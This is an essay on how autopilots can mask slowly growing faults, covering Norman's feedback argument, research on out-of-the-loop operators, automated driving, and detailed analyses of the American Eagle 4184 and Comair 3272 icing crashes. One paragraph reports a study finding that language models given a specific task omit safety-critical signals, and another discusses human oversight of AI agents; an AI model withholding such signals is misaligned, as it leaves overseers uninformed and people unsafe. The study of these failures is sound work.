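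Norman therefore claimed that automation of intermediate intelligence is the worst kind. People using very simple machines do the work themselves, so they know how it is going. A perfect machine would need no operator, so it would need no feedback. The autopilots of the 1980s fell in between. They could take over the flying, but they could not cope with every abnormality or discuss one with the crew. Norman wanted automation to become either less intelligent or more so. His title is slightly misleading, because he accepted that removing some existing automation might help.

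The usual remedy was to add alarms. Norman was as wary of alarms as Wiener and Curry were, and he gave this remedy as an example of what not to do. Each instrument had its own single alarm threshold, and the number of alarms grew, but they remained unreliable.

In a review of research on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) explain that such alarms fail because designers often set the threshold without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, and an alarm always catches it but also sounds wrongly on one flight in 100. Over 10,000 flights, crews would hear about 100 false alarms and one real one, so crews who learned to ignore the alarm would be right 99 per cent of the times it sounded.

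Norman wanted feedback to be more like cockpit conversation, continual and informative without being a nuisance. He admitted that nobody knew how to build it, and that existing attempts either gave people too little information or annoyed them with repeated comments. A competent programmer could easily write a monitor for one known problem, such as a control wheel that keeps turning, but the next problem would involve another system and a slightly different anomaly. A machine would need a model of how the fuel system works and what each setting implies to detect that one tank is draining while the engines draw from another.

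Norman's argument is too pessimistic about masking. A display that shows how hard the automation is correcting, and how close it is to its limit, needs little intelligence and can reveal many faults whose causes nobody foresaw. The kind of knowledge Norman had in mind is needed only to judge whether the effort is abnormal, as in Sriwijaya Air 182's right turn.

Language models now have much of the general knowledge that Norman thought was missing, and they can put an observation into ordinary words. They may therefore be intelligent enough to make the first officer's remark but still not volunteer it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when given a specific task, omit safety-critical signals they would otherwise report.

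### When a visible signal is not feedback

Norman concedes the most obvious objection to his argument, that the autopilot did give feedback by turning the control wheel in full view of the pilots. He says that none of his three cases lacked information in the technical sense; the trouble was that no person or system commented on it.

While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal re-run of the fuel leak in NASA's full-motion Boeing 727 simulator. The second officer had read the report of the original incident but still did not notice the wheel, because normal cockpit work had drawn his attention elsewhere. The group decided afterwards that the wheel was not a very noticeable clue. This was one crew and not a controlled test, but if someone who knows about the incident can miss the wheel, training crews to look at it is unlikely to be enough.

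Hutchins later saw something similar on real flights, as he describes in *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*. He watched five Boeing 757 departures from San Diego on a route with an altitude restriction, and three of the crews were surprised when the aircraft levelled off at that altitude. A page of the flight computer showed the restriction as text, but it was not obvious even to someone who had that page open.

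So "feedback" in Norman's argument has to mean information that people notice and can use. This definition could make the argument circular, because every missed fault would then be evidence of a lack of feedback, and no accident could count against the theory. Even the chime that the crew over the Everglades ignored would not be feedback. To test Norman's claim, a researcher has to describe the signal in advance, for example by how it reaches the pilot and what it is compared with, and then measure how often people respond.

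Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, summarise two results of this kind. Pilots who received visual alerts detected 83 per cent of changes in the automation's mode, while those who felt a vibration on the wrist detected all of them, and the vibration did not interfere with their visual tasks. In the second study, drivers had a display at the edge of their view that showed the distance and closing speed to the car ahead, relative to the cruise control's limits. They detected failures faster than drivers with the standard display. Both results suggest that a better signal helps people who are only monitoring. The car study is closer to masking, because a vibration can mark a single event such as a mode change, but a correction that keeps growing has no obvious moment to trigger one.

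Norman planned to replicate the fuel leak carefully and to turn his two thought experiments into a formal study. He and Hutchins shared the NASA grant that supported the work, but Hutchins's final report on the grant describes a different project, a touch display that shows pilots what the autopilot's modes are doing. According to UC San Diego, the group compared this display with the Boeing 747-400's interface in a NASA simulator. The report's conclusions and references don't mention the planned study, so Norman probably never ran it, or at least never published it.

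In the nearest later experiment, *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop, 2014) put ten crews of working Airbus A330 pilots through a simulated Atlantic flight. A tank leaked 1.5 kilograms of fuel a second while faults in the automatic fuel management obscured the leak. The experiment did not test Norman's argument about feedback, since all the crews had the same type of aircraft and displays. Even so, the fuel they would have had left on landing ranged from almost 4,500 kilograms to a shortfall of 500 kilograms.

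Crews who understood the fuel system and checked each other's actions tended to do better. Some of the others waited for further warnings or expected the broken automation to keep helping them. The experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot show what better feedback would have achieved. But the same displays can leave one crew well informed and another confused, as they did here, so the quality of feedback depends partly on what the crew already knows.

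### The case for active control

Norman's main opponents argue that taking people out of active control does harm however good the displays are. They call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested it with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that reproduces specialist judgement, did varying amounts of the work. People who kept more control lost track of the situation less, and those who lost track took longer to make decisions when the program failed.

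Endsley and Kiris list poor vigilance, passive processing of information and changes in feedback among the possible causes, and conclude that the shift from active to passive processing was most likely responsible. This is direct evidence against blaming feedback alone, although their task involved the sudden failure of an automated adviser, not a controller hiding a slow fault.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) similarly found that people in a simulated control task recovered less well from a failure when the automation had been carrying out the actions for them. Intermediate levels of automation gave mixed results, so they are not always the worst. The FAA takes the same view in a design standard, writing that a user's awareness of a system "cannot be sustained passively".

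Other researchers attribute problems to both poor feedback and the way automation changes people's work. Parasuraman and Riley list workload, the automation's reliability and how noticeable its indicators are among the factors that affect monitoring. They also criticise designers and managers who automate whatever they can and leave people with the remaining tasks. Lee and Seppelt treat changes in feedback and changes in the operator's task as separate sources of trouble, and warn that operators may not understand extra feedback without context.

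The two explanations are hard to separate because manual control also provides feedback. A driver who steers feels the forces on the wheel, and a lane-keeping system may remove that feeling while leaving the view of the road unchanged. The vocabulary overlaps too. Barshi, for example, describes people as out of the loop when they have either no control of a machine or no feedback on how the automatic controller is managing it.

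The best defense of Norman is that masking is a special case. Watching the controlled variable more closely does not help while the automation is holding it steady, so the pilot needs information about the correction whichever theory is right. Flying by hand supplies that information through the pilot's arms, but it also brings back the workload and human error that automation was meant to reduce. A good signal could also make a passive person active, as the second officer's remark did with the captain in the fuel leak.

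This reply is more convincing about detecting a fault than about dealing with it. A clear signal might tell a pilot that the autopilot is close to its limit, but the pilot still has to work out why and then fly an aircraft that is out of balance. Norman acknowledged that reliance on automation may have weakened manual skills, and a better display would not restore them. If Norman is right, people who passively monitor the automation with a good effort display should notice a slow fault about as early as people flying by hand, but Endsley and Kiris's results suggest that they would still be slower to decide what to do.

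A similar dispute arises over human oversight of AI agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of automated systems weakens the skills that overseers need. They draw on both sides of the dispute, recommending that organisations rotate overseers and preserve their skills, and that interfaces help people regain their grasp of what an agent is doing. Agents often produce more text than anyone can review, so an important signal may be lost among hundreds of unimportant ones. This is a position paper based on other people's studies, so it doesn't establish which remedy would help more.

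### From cockpits to cars

About fifteen years after publishing *Problem of Automation* (1990), Norman added a note to it on his website saying it was still relevant, especially as automation moved into cars. He developed the point in *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), a talk to a conference on automated vehicles. He favoured fully automated cars and expected them to prevent many accidents. He saw the danger in the years before full automation, when a car would drive itself most of the time but sometimes need a person to take over at once.

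Airliners cruise several miles up, so a trained crew may have minutes to sort out a problem. Norman said a driver has one or two seconds. At 60 miles an hour a car covers about 90 feet each second, so in two seconds it could travel about 180 feet before the driver responds effectively.

By this time Norman had moved closer to his opponents' view. He now stressed, as Bainbridge had, that people are poor at supervising a system when they have nothing to do, and added that better automation makes this worse by leaving them even less to do. He also summarised his earlier paper as a warning that supervisors would become complacent, although its argument had been about machines that give too little feedback. His new slogan was "collaboration, not supervision". Drivers would still decide where to go, when to turn and how fast to travel, while the car handled the precise steering and braking.

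He still called for feedback, but now specified that the automation should show the driver what it is compensating for and, most importantly, when it is nearing its limits. One of his models was the parking sensor, whose beeps come faster as the car approaches an obstacle. Unlike an alarm with a single threshold, the beeps show how quickly the margin is shrinking.

Both parts of the proposal are necessary. A driver who chooses the route and the speed stays busy, but making those choices doesn't help the driver notice that a lane-keeping system is pulling harder and harder to one side. The driver would still need a signal like the parking sensor's, linked to how hard the system is steering.

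Casner (2019), a NASA researcher who had worked with Norman on automated driving, put more emphasis on education. Cockpit automation prevented many familiar types of crash but led to new types, and airlines worked hard to teach pilots about the new ones. Drivers mostly get some extra pages in an owner's manual that they seldom open. Education could help drivers understand what a rising signal means, but the case of the second officer in Norman's simulator suggests that it will not make people notice a faint one.

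## American Eagle 4184: what the autopilot hid and what it did not

Ice can build up on a wing as gradually as fuel can leak from one, and an autopilot can hold the aircraft steady through both. A week after an airliner crashed in icing conditions near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994, US investigators wrote that an autopilot could mask this kind of problem. The evidence they gathered over the next two years only partly supports this, because the ice did grow slowly but the autopilot probably had little to correct until the last second.

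### The holding pattern

On 31 October 1994, American Eagle flight 4184 left Indianapolis for Chicago with 68 people aboard. The aircraft was an ATR 72, a French-built airliner with two propeller engines. Bad weather was slowing arrivals at Chicago, so controllers told the crew to circle at 10,000 feet. According to the NTSB's final report, *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996), the crew entered this holding pattern at 15:24:39 and stayed in it, on autopilot, for just over half an hour.

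The air there was about 3 degrees Celsius below freezing, but the cloud contained drizzle and rain that was still liquid and would freeze on hitting an aircraft. Some drops were probably as much as 2 millimetres across, whereas the icing standard that the ATR 72 had met covered average droplet sizes only up to 0.05 millimetres.

The ATR 72 removes ice with rubber boots along the front edges of its wings, which inflate at regular intervals to crack the ice off. On the upper surface, the boots covered the front 7 per cent of the wing. Large drops are heavier than ordinary cloud droplets and tend to strike further back. The boots cleared the ice that formed on them, but a jagged ridge of ice remained just behind them, ahead of the ailerons.

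The ridge grew mainly after 15:33, when the captain remarked that the nose was high and the crew lowered the flaps (panels at the rear of the wing that add lift) to 15 degrees. This let the aircraft fly with its nose lower, and its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, fell from 5 degrees to about zero. At a lower angle, ice forms further back on the wing's upper surface. Later tests showed that ice collected with the flaps down also added less drag, so the crew could see little sign of it in the airspeed.

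The crew switched on the deicing boots at 15:41. At 15:48 one of the pilots said "I'm showing some ice now", and at 15:55 the first officer said "we still got ice". The crew did not discuss the ice further.

Controllers then cleared the flight down to 8,000 feet. Half a minute into the descent, in a gentle right turn, a warning sounded because the aircraft was flying too fast for its flap setting, and the crew retracted the flaps. This reduced the wing's lift, so the autopilot raised the nose to hold the descent rate the crew had selected. About ten seconds after the warning, the angle of attack passed 5 degrees. The ailerons began to move to the right, and half a second later they swung almost to their limit and the autopilot disconnected.

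The aircraft rolled 77 degrees to the right before it began to roll back. As the pilots pulled the nose up, the angle of attack passed 5 degrees again and the ailerons swung over a second time. The aircraft rolled one and a quarter times in nine seconds. The pilots regained control of the ailerons at about 6,000 feet, when they pulled less hard on their control columns, but by then the aircraft was diving steeply. It crashed into a soybean field about 24 seconds after the first roll began, killing everyone aboard.

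### How an aileron can move by itself

The hinge moment is the turning force that the air exerts on an aileron about its hinge. Normally it pushes the aileron back towards the centre, and it gets stronger the further the pilot moves the aileron. The ATR 72's ailerons have no hydraulic power, so the pilots move them by muscle, through cables and rods. Small surfaces on the ailerons use the airflow to reduce the effort needed.

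A ridge of ice can upset this arrangement. As the angle of attack rises, air passing over the ridge stops following the wing's surface and becomes turbulent around the aileron. The changed pressure can then pull the aileron upwards. On flight 4184 this happened on the right wing, which reduced lift on that side and rolled the aircraft right. The linkage between the ailerons moved the left one down. The hinge moment had reversed, so the air was now pushing the aileron away from the centre.

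ATR, the manufacturer, knew about hinge moment reversal from its own flight tests. On the finished design with a clean wing, it occurred at an angle of attack of 25 degrees or more, and ATR had set the stall warning to activate well below that. With the ridge in place, the reversal occurred at about 5 degrees, before the angle was high enough to trigger the warning.

The ailerons moved at more than 50 degrees a second, while a pilot can move them at about 30 and the autopilot's motor at about 9. The autopilot was designed to disconnect if they moved faster than 3.6 degrees a second, so their speed made it disengage. The autopilot on China Airlines 006, by contrast, had spent more than a minute at the limit of how far it could turn the control wheel.

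ATR estimated that a pilot would have needed about 60 pounds (27 kilograms) of force on the control wheel to keep the wings level. US rules allowed that much force for a short time, but a pilot who had felt nothing unusual until then would have had to apply it immediately.

### The letter of 7 November

In its *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter sent to the FAA a week after the crash, the NTSB wrote that the accident and earlier incidents involving the ATR 42, a shorter version of the aircraft, indicated that using the autopilot "can mask the onset of the lateral control instability". The Board believed that the autopilot compensates for changes in the hinge moment until the force or the position error reaches a set threshold, and that it then disengages and the ailerons react to the abnormal force.

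This is the disengagement case from the worked example, with the hinge moment as the disturbance. But the Board stated this as its belief about how the system works and cited no measurement of the autopilot's effort on this flight. The flight recorder did not record the force on the control wheel.

The Board was also unsure how much hand-flying would help. The FAA had just banned the autopilot in icing on both types, and the Board thought this might be the agency's most useful measure, because pilots flying by hand might feel the forces change in time to act. But it warned that the onset might be rapid, and that it was "not certain that the pilot would be able to recover" from a full deflection of the ailerons. It urged the FAA to keep both types out of known icing conditions until tests had shown how they behaved.

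The NTSB did not mention masking in any of its 43 findings, even after revising seven of them in 2002. The Board emphasised that the crew would probably have left the area if they could have seen the ridge. It also found that the certification standard did not cover freezing drizzle or freezing rain, and that the manufacturer had not adequately warned airlines about the reversal. It concluded that the sudden onset of a 60-pound force, without warning or training, would most likely prevent a timely recovery. None of this contradicts the letter, but the Board had far more evidence by then and did not repeat the claim.

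### Mosinee and the autopilot ban

The idea of banning the autopilot predated the Roselawn accident. On 22 December 1988, an ATR 42 from the same airline, Simmons, was in a turn with the autopilot engaged near Mosinee, Wisconsin, in what ATR later described as freezing rain. The autopilot disengaged, the ailerons moved to 12.5 degrees by themselves, and the aircraft banked to 80 degrees. The crew recovered after losing 600 feet.

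The FAA then prohibited pilots from using the ATR 42's autopilot in icing conditions or when freezing rain was forecast or reported. It also required a warning in the flight manual that ice could increase the forces needed to move the ailerons.

To fix the problem, ATR added vortex generators, small devices on top of the wing ahead of the ailerons that help the air stay attached to the surface. In September 1992 the FAA required them on the ATR 42 and lifted the autopilot ban for aircraft that had them. It reasoned that removing the source of the problem would be safer in the long run than relying on special procedures. The ATR 72 had vortex generators from the start, so the ban never applied to it.

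The NTSB concluded that the FAA had misunderstood what vortex generators do. The devices delay the reversal to a higher angle of attack but do not eliminate it, and a ridge of ice can lower that angle again. The special procedure was therefore dropped even though the hazard remained. The aircraft that crashed at Roselawn had vortex generators and was flying on autopilot in icing, as its manuals allowed.

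On 4 November 1994, four days after the crash, the FAA restored the ban on the ATR 42 and extended it to the ATR 72. In December it prohibited both types from flying into known or forecast icing. It relaxed this prohibition a month later for operators that adopted new restrictions and procedures. By June 1995 all US ATR 42s and 72s had larger de-icing boots, which covered the front 12.5 per cent of the upper wing surface.

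Later rules used the masking argument, although the Board left it out of its findings. The FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, a page of lessons from the accident, describes directives for 27 aircraft models with de-icing boots and unpowered roll controls. They forbid using the autopilot when pilots see signs of severe icing, because it "may mask tactile cues" that the handling is getting worse. Pilots must take a firm hold of the control wheel before disengaging the autopilot.

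### The French dissent

France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, put much more of the blame on the crew. It said the pilots knew they were in icing conditions but never discussed how serious the icing was, and did not make a report that would have led controllers to move them. The bureau also held that the airline's manual provided only for holding with the flaps up, and that the crew's use of flaps had created the critical ridge of ice. It accused the captain of leaving the operation of the aircraft entirely to the first officer.

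The cockpit recording gives some support to this account. It includes about 15 minutes of personal conversation between the captain and a flight attendant and about 18 minutes of music from a radio station. The captain also left the cockpit for about five minutes to use the toilet. The NTSB originally wrote that the flight attendant's presence and the conversations had not contributed to the accident, but removed that sentence in 2002.

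The criticism about the flaps is physically correct but unfair to the pilots. Tests confirmed that the most severe reversals occurred when ice collected with the flaps down and the flaps were then raised, and the FAA later restricted the use of flaps in icing. But the ATR 72's flight manual did not prohibit holding with flaps extended in icing, and a 1992 ATR brochure had even advised crews to extend them in freezing rain. At the NTSB's public hearing, ATR's chief test pilot said nobody had known that this flap setting would make the problem worse.

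The BEA accepted that neither the investigators, the regulators nor the manufacturer had anticipated the mechanism, which makes it hard to expect that of the crew. The BEA also had reason to defend the French manufacturer and the French regulator, because the Board had blamed both in its original statement of probable cause. In 2002 the Board revised the statement, removing that blame and saying only that the aircraft was susceptible to the loss of control and that the crew could not recover.

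The BEA also cited flight tests to argue that the aircraft was recoverable after the first roll. This may be true, but test pilots know that the ailerons are about to move and how to respond. The crew of flight 4184 had to work out, probably in cloud, that they needed to lower the nose of an aircraft that was already descending.

Much of the French argument concerns leaving the icing conditions earlier. The pilots could have asked for another altitude whether or not the autopilot was on, and they could tell there was ice without feeling it in the controls. But they had no reason to think this ice was different from the ice they had flown through in other winters.

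### How much was there to mask?

The available evidence suggests that the accident does not fit the pattern closely, because the autopilot did not have to compensate more and more as the ridge grew. ATR's simulations, based on the recorder data, indicated that the ailerons had worked normally during the departure, the climb and the initial descent. The simulations showed only a slight pull to the right just before the upset.

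The aircraft also had a kind of effort display, a message that could alert the crew when the aircraft was out of trim in roll and the autopilot had to hold one wing up or down. On flight 4184 the message appeared only as the autopilot disconnected. Its threshold may have been too high, but its late appearance, together with the simulations, suggests that the autopilot had not been making much sustained effort.

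Tests with artificial ice help explain why. Engineers first flew an ATR 72 behind an Air Force tanker that sprayed water into freezing air, then attached copies of the resulting ice to the wings for flights in dry air. A ridge had to be at least half an inch (13 millimetres) high to cause an early reversal, and a higher ridge made the reversal only slightly more severe. Even a ridge of that height caused no reversal until the angle of attack was high enough, and with the flaps down the aircraft flew well below that angle.

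The fault grew for more than 20 minutes, but the disturbance that the autopilot had to counter probably stayed small until the flaps came up and the nose rose. It then increased almost at once. For the autopilot, this was more like a sudden failure than a slowly growing disturbance, so an alert at half its authority would have given no useful warning.

In those last seconds, the autopilot compensated in pitch rather than roll. It raised the nose to hold the rate of descent, which pushed the angle of attack past the point where the ailerons became unstable. This helped to trigger the upset but had little to do with hiding it. A person flying by hand might well have done the same, since the pilots pulled the nose up through 5 degrees during the recovery.

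The deicing boots may have hidden more than the autopilot did. They kept the front edges of the wings fairly clear, and the NTSB thought the ice the crew could see had probably looked harmless. It concluded that the crew would probably have left the icing conditions if ice had built up where they could see it. But the boots are not compensating automation in the strict sense, because they inflate on a timer and do not measure the ice.

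Some of the earlier ATR 42 incidents fit the masking pattern better. In all five that occurred in freezing drizzle or freezing rain, ice had slowed the aircraft and its nose had risen before the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft rolled. One was an Air Mauritius flight over the Indian Ocean in April 1991. ATR concluded that ice had made one wing heavy, that the autopilot had difficulty controlling the imbalance, and that the unusual forces when it disconnected led to a 40-degree roll. ATR thought an indication of the roll imbalance would have limited the roll.

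On flight 4184, the autopilot seems to have been holding up a heavy wing without the pilots knowing how much correction this took. The NTSB's letter drew on the ATR 42 incidents as well as this accident, so its claim is better supported for these aircraft in general than for flight 4184. Comair 3272, which crashed in 1997 after ice gradually slowed it on autopilot, is the clearer example among fatal icing accidents. Flight 4184 lost speed only slightly and intermittently, so alerts for lost performance, like those ATR introduced later, would have had much less to detect.

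### Would hand-flying have helped?

The best evidence on this question comes from an incident at Newark, New Jersey, in March 1993, when an ATR 42 rolled sharply to the right as its autopilot disconnected in icing. The crew recovered and flew on by hand, but the aircraft rolled three more times. Before the last roll, the pilots noticed that the controls had become "spongy", and they could feel rough air over the ailerons.

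Hand-flying therefore gave the crew a warning, but they reported it for only one of the three rolls they had while flying by hand. By then they were expecting trouble, and the warning did not prevent the roll. There may have been even less to feel on flight 4184, because the ailerons reached almost full deflection less than a second after the angle of attack reached 5 degrees. After the accident, a team of American and French certification specialists recommended judging such deflections by a standard already used for autopilot failures in cruise, which allows pilots three seconds to recognise the problem.

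A pilot flying by hand would have had one advantage: already holding the wheel. In its analysis of another incident, over Massachusetts in January 1994, ATR noted that the roll was worse because nobody was holding the controls when the autopilot disconnected. Even with no earlier warning, a pilot holding the wheel might have slowed the ailerons or stopped them short of their limit. This is a good reason to ban the autopilot in severe icing even if it masks nothing. But the pilot would still have had to resist about 60 pounds of force without notice and then lower the nose, which the NTSB thought might go against a pilot's natural reaction.

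## Comair 3272: gradual icing under an engaged autopilot

A little over two years after the Roselawn crash, Comair 3272, another commuter turboprop, rolled out of control in ice with its autopilot engaged. This time the flight recorder shows the autopilot applying increasing correction for 14 seconds before it disengaged.

On 9 January 1997, Comair flight 3272 was approaching Detroit from the Cincinnati area when it rolled almost upside down at 4,000 feet and dived into a field near Monroe, Michigan, killing all 29 people aboard. The aircraft was an EMB-120, a twin-propeller airliner built by Embraer of Brazil.

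### Ice that was hard to see

The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) explains how investigators used drag to work out when the ice formed. They put the recorder data into Embraer's simulator and added drag until the simulated aircraft flew like the real one. At 8,000 feet, no extra drag was needed. Two minutes later, at 7,000 feet, they had to add 80 drag counts (lowering the landing gear adds about 300). At 4,500 feet, 42 seconds before the autopilot disengaged, they had to add 230. Embraer had measured only 80 when it test-flew the same type of aircraft with three-inch horns of artificial ice on the surfaces that have no ice protection. Part of the rise on flight 3272 came from a higher angle of attack, but the ice was clearly adding a lot of drag.

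The ice on the wing was probably also very thin. In a NASA icing tunnel, five minutes in similar conditions left at most a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) of ice on a section of the same type of wing. The ice was as rough as sandpaper and so translucent that observers at the tunnel window had trouble seeing it. In some runs, a small ridge also formed. NASA's calculations indicated that a thin, rough layer with such a ridge could make the wing stall earlier and more abruptly than the three-inch ice horns.

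The pilots had turned on the heating for the propellers and windscreen by 15:48, but they did not use the deicing boots on the wings. Comair told its pilots to wait until the ice was a quarter to half an inch thick. Like much of the industry, the airline feared that inflating the boots too early would push the ice outwards into a shell that the boots could no longer break. Embraer had changed its procedure in April 1996, telling pilots to use the boots at the first sign of ice, but only two of the seven US airlines flying the type had adopted the change.

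The EMB-120's autopilot does not control engine power, so extra drag should show up either as falling airspeed or as a need for more power. Both were hard to notice on this flight. Controllers were slowing the aircraft from 190 knots to 170 and then to 150, so falling airspeed was expected, and the engines were near idle for the last part of the descent.

The NTSB concluded that the pilots might not have perceived the gradual deterioration because they were using the autopilot during a series of descents, turns, power changes and speed reductions. The autopilot is only part of this explanation, because a pilot flying by hand through the same changes would also have had no steady condition to compare against.

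### The last half-minute

At 15:53:59 a controller told the crew to turn left to a heading of 090 degrees. The aircraft was levelling off at 4,000 feet and slowing towards 150 knots with its flaps up. In the mode the crew were using, the autopilot could command a bank of about 25 degrees, or 27.5 at most.

| Time | Airspeed | Left bank | Control wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:54:10 | 155 knots | 22° | about centred |
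| 15:54:13 | 151.5 knots | 27° | 5–6° right |
| 15:54:23 | 146–147 knots | 38° | 19.5° right |
| 15:54:24 | 146 knots | 45° | autopilot disengages |
| 15:54:26 | – | about 140° | about 19° left |

Until 15:54:15, the attitude display showed an ordinary left turn while the autopilot turned the wheel right to hold the bank at its limit. This was masking in the strict sense, and it lasted about five seconds. After that, the bank was steeper than the autopilot would command, and the display showed this for nine seconds before the autopilot disengaged.

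The pilots began adding power at about 15:54:16, and less than five seconds later the captain pointed out the low-speed indicator to the first officer, who was flying. The Board thought they were unlikely to notice the subtle signs of the roll because they were distracted by the airspeed.

The control wheel turned right while the airplane was turning left, which was a clearer sign than on Sriwijaya Air 182, where the wheel and the turn went the same way. But the wheel moved no more than 10 degrees until about eight seconds before the upset. In the simulator, investigators noticed that the left grip of the ram's-horn-shaped wheel rose in the last three or four seconds and sometimes hid part of the instrument panel.

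The wheel's angle was also a misleading guide to the remaining margin. The wheel can turn 45 degrees each way, so at 19.5 degrees more than half its travel was unused, but the autopilot was limited by force. Embraer calculated that just before disengaging, the autopilot was applying about 43 pounds (20 kilograms) to the wheel, which corresponds to the electronic limit on its motor. A mark on the wheel could have shown the limit on the China Airlines 747, where the limit was an angle, but a useful display on the EMB-120 would have had to show force.

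The correction may have made the roll worse. The autopilot lowered the left aileron to roll the aircraft right. Wind tunnel research and NASA's calculations indicated that on an iced wing at a high angle of attack, a lowered aileron can make the air separate from the wing, which weakens or reverses the correction.

### After the autopilot disengaged

The autopilot is designed to disengage when the bank exceeds 45 degrees, because its sensors become less accurate in extreme attitudes. In the worked example, disengagement cut the correction to zero, but on flight 3272 it reversed the correction. Once the motor released the ailerons, they swung to the opposite side, and within two seconds the control wheel moved from 19.5 degrees right to 21.4 degrees left. Calculations put the ailerons' natural resting position in that airflow at almost exactly this point, so the swing could have happened without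 a pilot turning the wheel the wrong way.

The aircraft rolled at up to 67 degrees a second. Investigators attributed up to 49 degrees a second to the movement of the wheel, 12 to ice reducing lift more on the left wing than the right, and 5 to the increase in engine power. Losing the autopilot's correction therefore contributed much more to the sudden roll than the uneven lift that the correction had been countering.

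The stall warning, which shakes the control column, was set for a wing without ice and came too late to help. The pilots began turning the wheel against the roll within a second or so, but the nose dropped to 50 degrees below the horizon. The aircraft hit the ground about 16 seconds after the autopilot disengaged.

Embraer's simulator sessions suggest that little separated a normal turn from the accident. In the last seconds, the right engine produced much more torque than the left, which pushed the aircraft further into its left roll. When the simulator pilot applied similarly uneven power three seconds earlier, at 155 knots, the autopilot held the bank at its limit and there was no upset. Applying equal power to both engines prevented an upset at 150 knots but not at 145. Without the ice, uneven power caused no upset at the accident speed. The NTSB added that the pilots could have kept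 control, almost until the autopilot disengaged, by reducing the angle of attack.

### The Board's findings on masking

The NTSB found that the autopilot appeared to be working normally and had disconnected as designed. It also found that pilots flying by hand would likely have noticed the growing force needed to hold the bank, and would have increased their speed or otherwise avoided the loss of control.

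This finding is more convincing than the same claim about American Eagle 4184, whose ailerons moved almost fully in less than a second. On Comair 3272, the force on the wheel grew to about 43 pounds over 14 seconds, and a pilot supplying that force would almost certainly have noticed it. But the finding is an inference from the recorder data, and the Board reported no test in which crews flew the same approach by hand.

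For support, the NTSB compared the accident with a March 1998 incident involving another EMB-120, Westair flight 7233. Its pilots felt the aircraft shudder and switched off the autopilot. The aircraft then rolled from side to side and dropped 600 feet below its assigned altitude, but they regained control. It probably helped that their hands were on the wheel when the autopilot disengaged. The comparison is imperfect because these pilots said they had also turned on the deicing boots. They had also noticed the problem while the autopilot was still engaged, since it could not mask a shudder in the airframe.

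The FAA's *Comair Flight 3272, N265CA*, a page of lessons from the accident, describes six earlier icing incidents on the same aircraft type. In four, the autopilot was engaged when the trouble began. In another, at Clermont-Ferrand in France in 1991, the captain had already disconnected it to slow a descent, but the aircraft still slowed to 150 knots, rolled to the right and lost about 1,000 feet. Hand-flying may make a crew more likely to notice ice, but it does not guarantee it.

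The Board also found that the pilots might have avoided the upset if they had been warned when the bank first exceeded the autopilot's limit. The aircraft's bank-angle warning was set at 50 degrees, but the autopilot disengaged at 45. AlliedSignal, which made the warning system, had originally chosen 40 degrees, but the FAA wanted a higher figure because it expected too many nuisance warnings during pilot training. AlliedSignal told investigators that it would be fairly simple to use a lower threshold, such as 30 degrees, whenever the autopilot was engaged.

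On this flight, a warning at 30 degrees would have sounded about eight seconds before the autopilot disengaged. Judging by the simulator results, that was probably enough time for a crew who immediately lowered the nose or added power evenly. It would not have been enough for a crew who first had to work out what was wrong. The captain of Sriwijaya Air 182 initially turned the wrong way after a bank warning.

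In 1992, the Board had asked for similar warnings on Boeing 747s after a cargo flight rolled slowly past 90 degrees on autopilot and lost about 10,000 feet. The FAA declined to require them in April 1997, three months after the Comair crash. It reasoned that such incidents happened less than once per 100,000 flight hours and that Boeing was already fitting bank warnings to new 747s.

### Why the probable cause leaves out the autopilot

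The NTSB found that the probable cause was the FAA's failure to set adequate standards for certifying aircraft for flight in icing, to ensure that airlines adopted the approved deicing procedure, and to require adequate minimum airspeeds. It named the crew's decision to fly near the lower end of the speed range with the flaps up, and Comair's unclear guidance on speeds, as contributing factors. When investigators asked 16 Comair pilots for the minimum speed in ice with flaps up, several said 160 or 170 knots, but three gave figures below 150 without mentioning ice.

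This order of blame is reasonable. If the pilots had used the deicing boots or kept to 170 knots, the autopilot would have had much less to mask. The autopilot could not have caused the accident without the ice, and a crew flying by hand could still have stalled an iced wing at 150 knots.

An FAA engineer had already raised concern about the autopilot in January 1996. In a draft memo reviewing the six earlier incidents, the engineer wrote that the autopilot's design apparently did not give pilots enough time to react and prevent a roll. The FAA later said that the memo was one engineer's assessment, not its official position, and that none of the six crews had been using the deicing boots. The NTSB thought the accident would likely have been avoided if the FAA had responded properly to the memo, to the earlier accidents or to the NTSB's own 1981 icing recommendations.

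Comair had also identified part of the problem in December 1995, when it sent its pilots a memo telling them to use the autopilot in ice only in a climb mode that holds airspeed. If drag increases in that mode, the aircraft loses height or climbs less. The memo warned that other modes would let the aircraft slow down. Flight 3272 was holding altitude, so the autopilot kept raising the nose as the speed fell. Changing which variable the autopilot holds does not remove the fault, but it changes which instrument shows it. An aircraft that has to stay at an assigned altitude cannot use the climb mode for long unless someone adjusts the power.

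### The dispute over hand-flying

Comair's manuals already banned using the autopilot in severe icing, but that rule doesn't help a crew who see no significant ice. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to require pilots of turboprop airliners to disengage the autopilot and fly by hand whenever they activate the anti-ice systems. The Comair pilots had activated theirs about six minutes before the upset, so under the proposed rule they would have been flying by hand the whole time the drag was building up.

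The main objection to banning the autopilot in icing is workload. An airline pilot quoted in *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing*, an article in the aviation trade publication AIN, said that flying in ice can be extremely busy and that the autopilot is there to help. A ban could therefore have unintended consequences. A pilot flying by hand has less attention for airspeed, and falling airspeed was central to this accident.

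The Board later accepted part of this objection. In January 2006, the autopilot of an American Eagle Saab 340 shut off in ice as the plane climbed out of San Luis Obispo, California, and the plane lost 5,000 feet before the pilots recovered. According to AIN's *Icing- and Autopilot-related Incidents*, the Board then recommended that turboprop pilots fly by hand in icing "except during intermittent periods of high workload".

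This exception makes the rule more practical, but it might have covered the Comair crew. In its report on flight 3272, the Board called the approach a high-workload phase. The pilots were working through a checklist, following repeated instructions from controllers and talking to the company about their gate and fuel. They could reasonably have left the autopilot on for much of the last six minutes.

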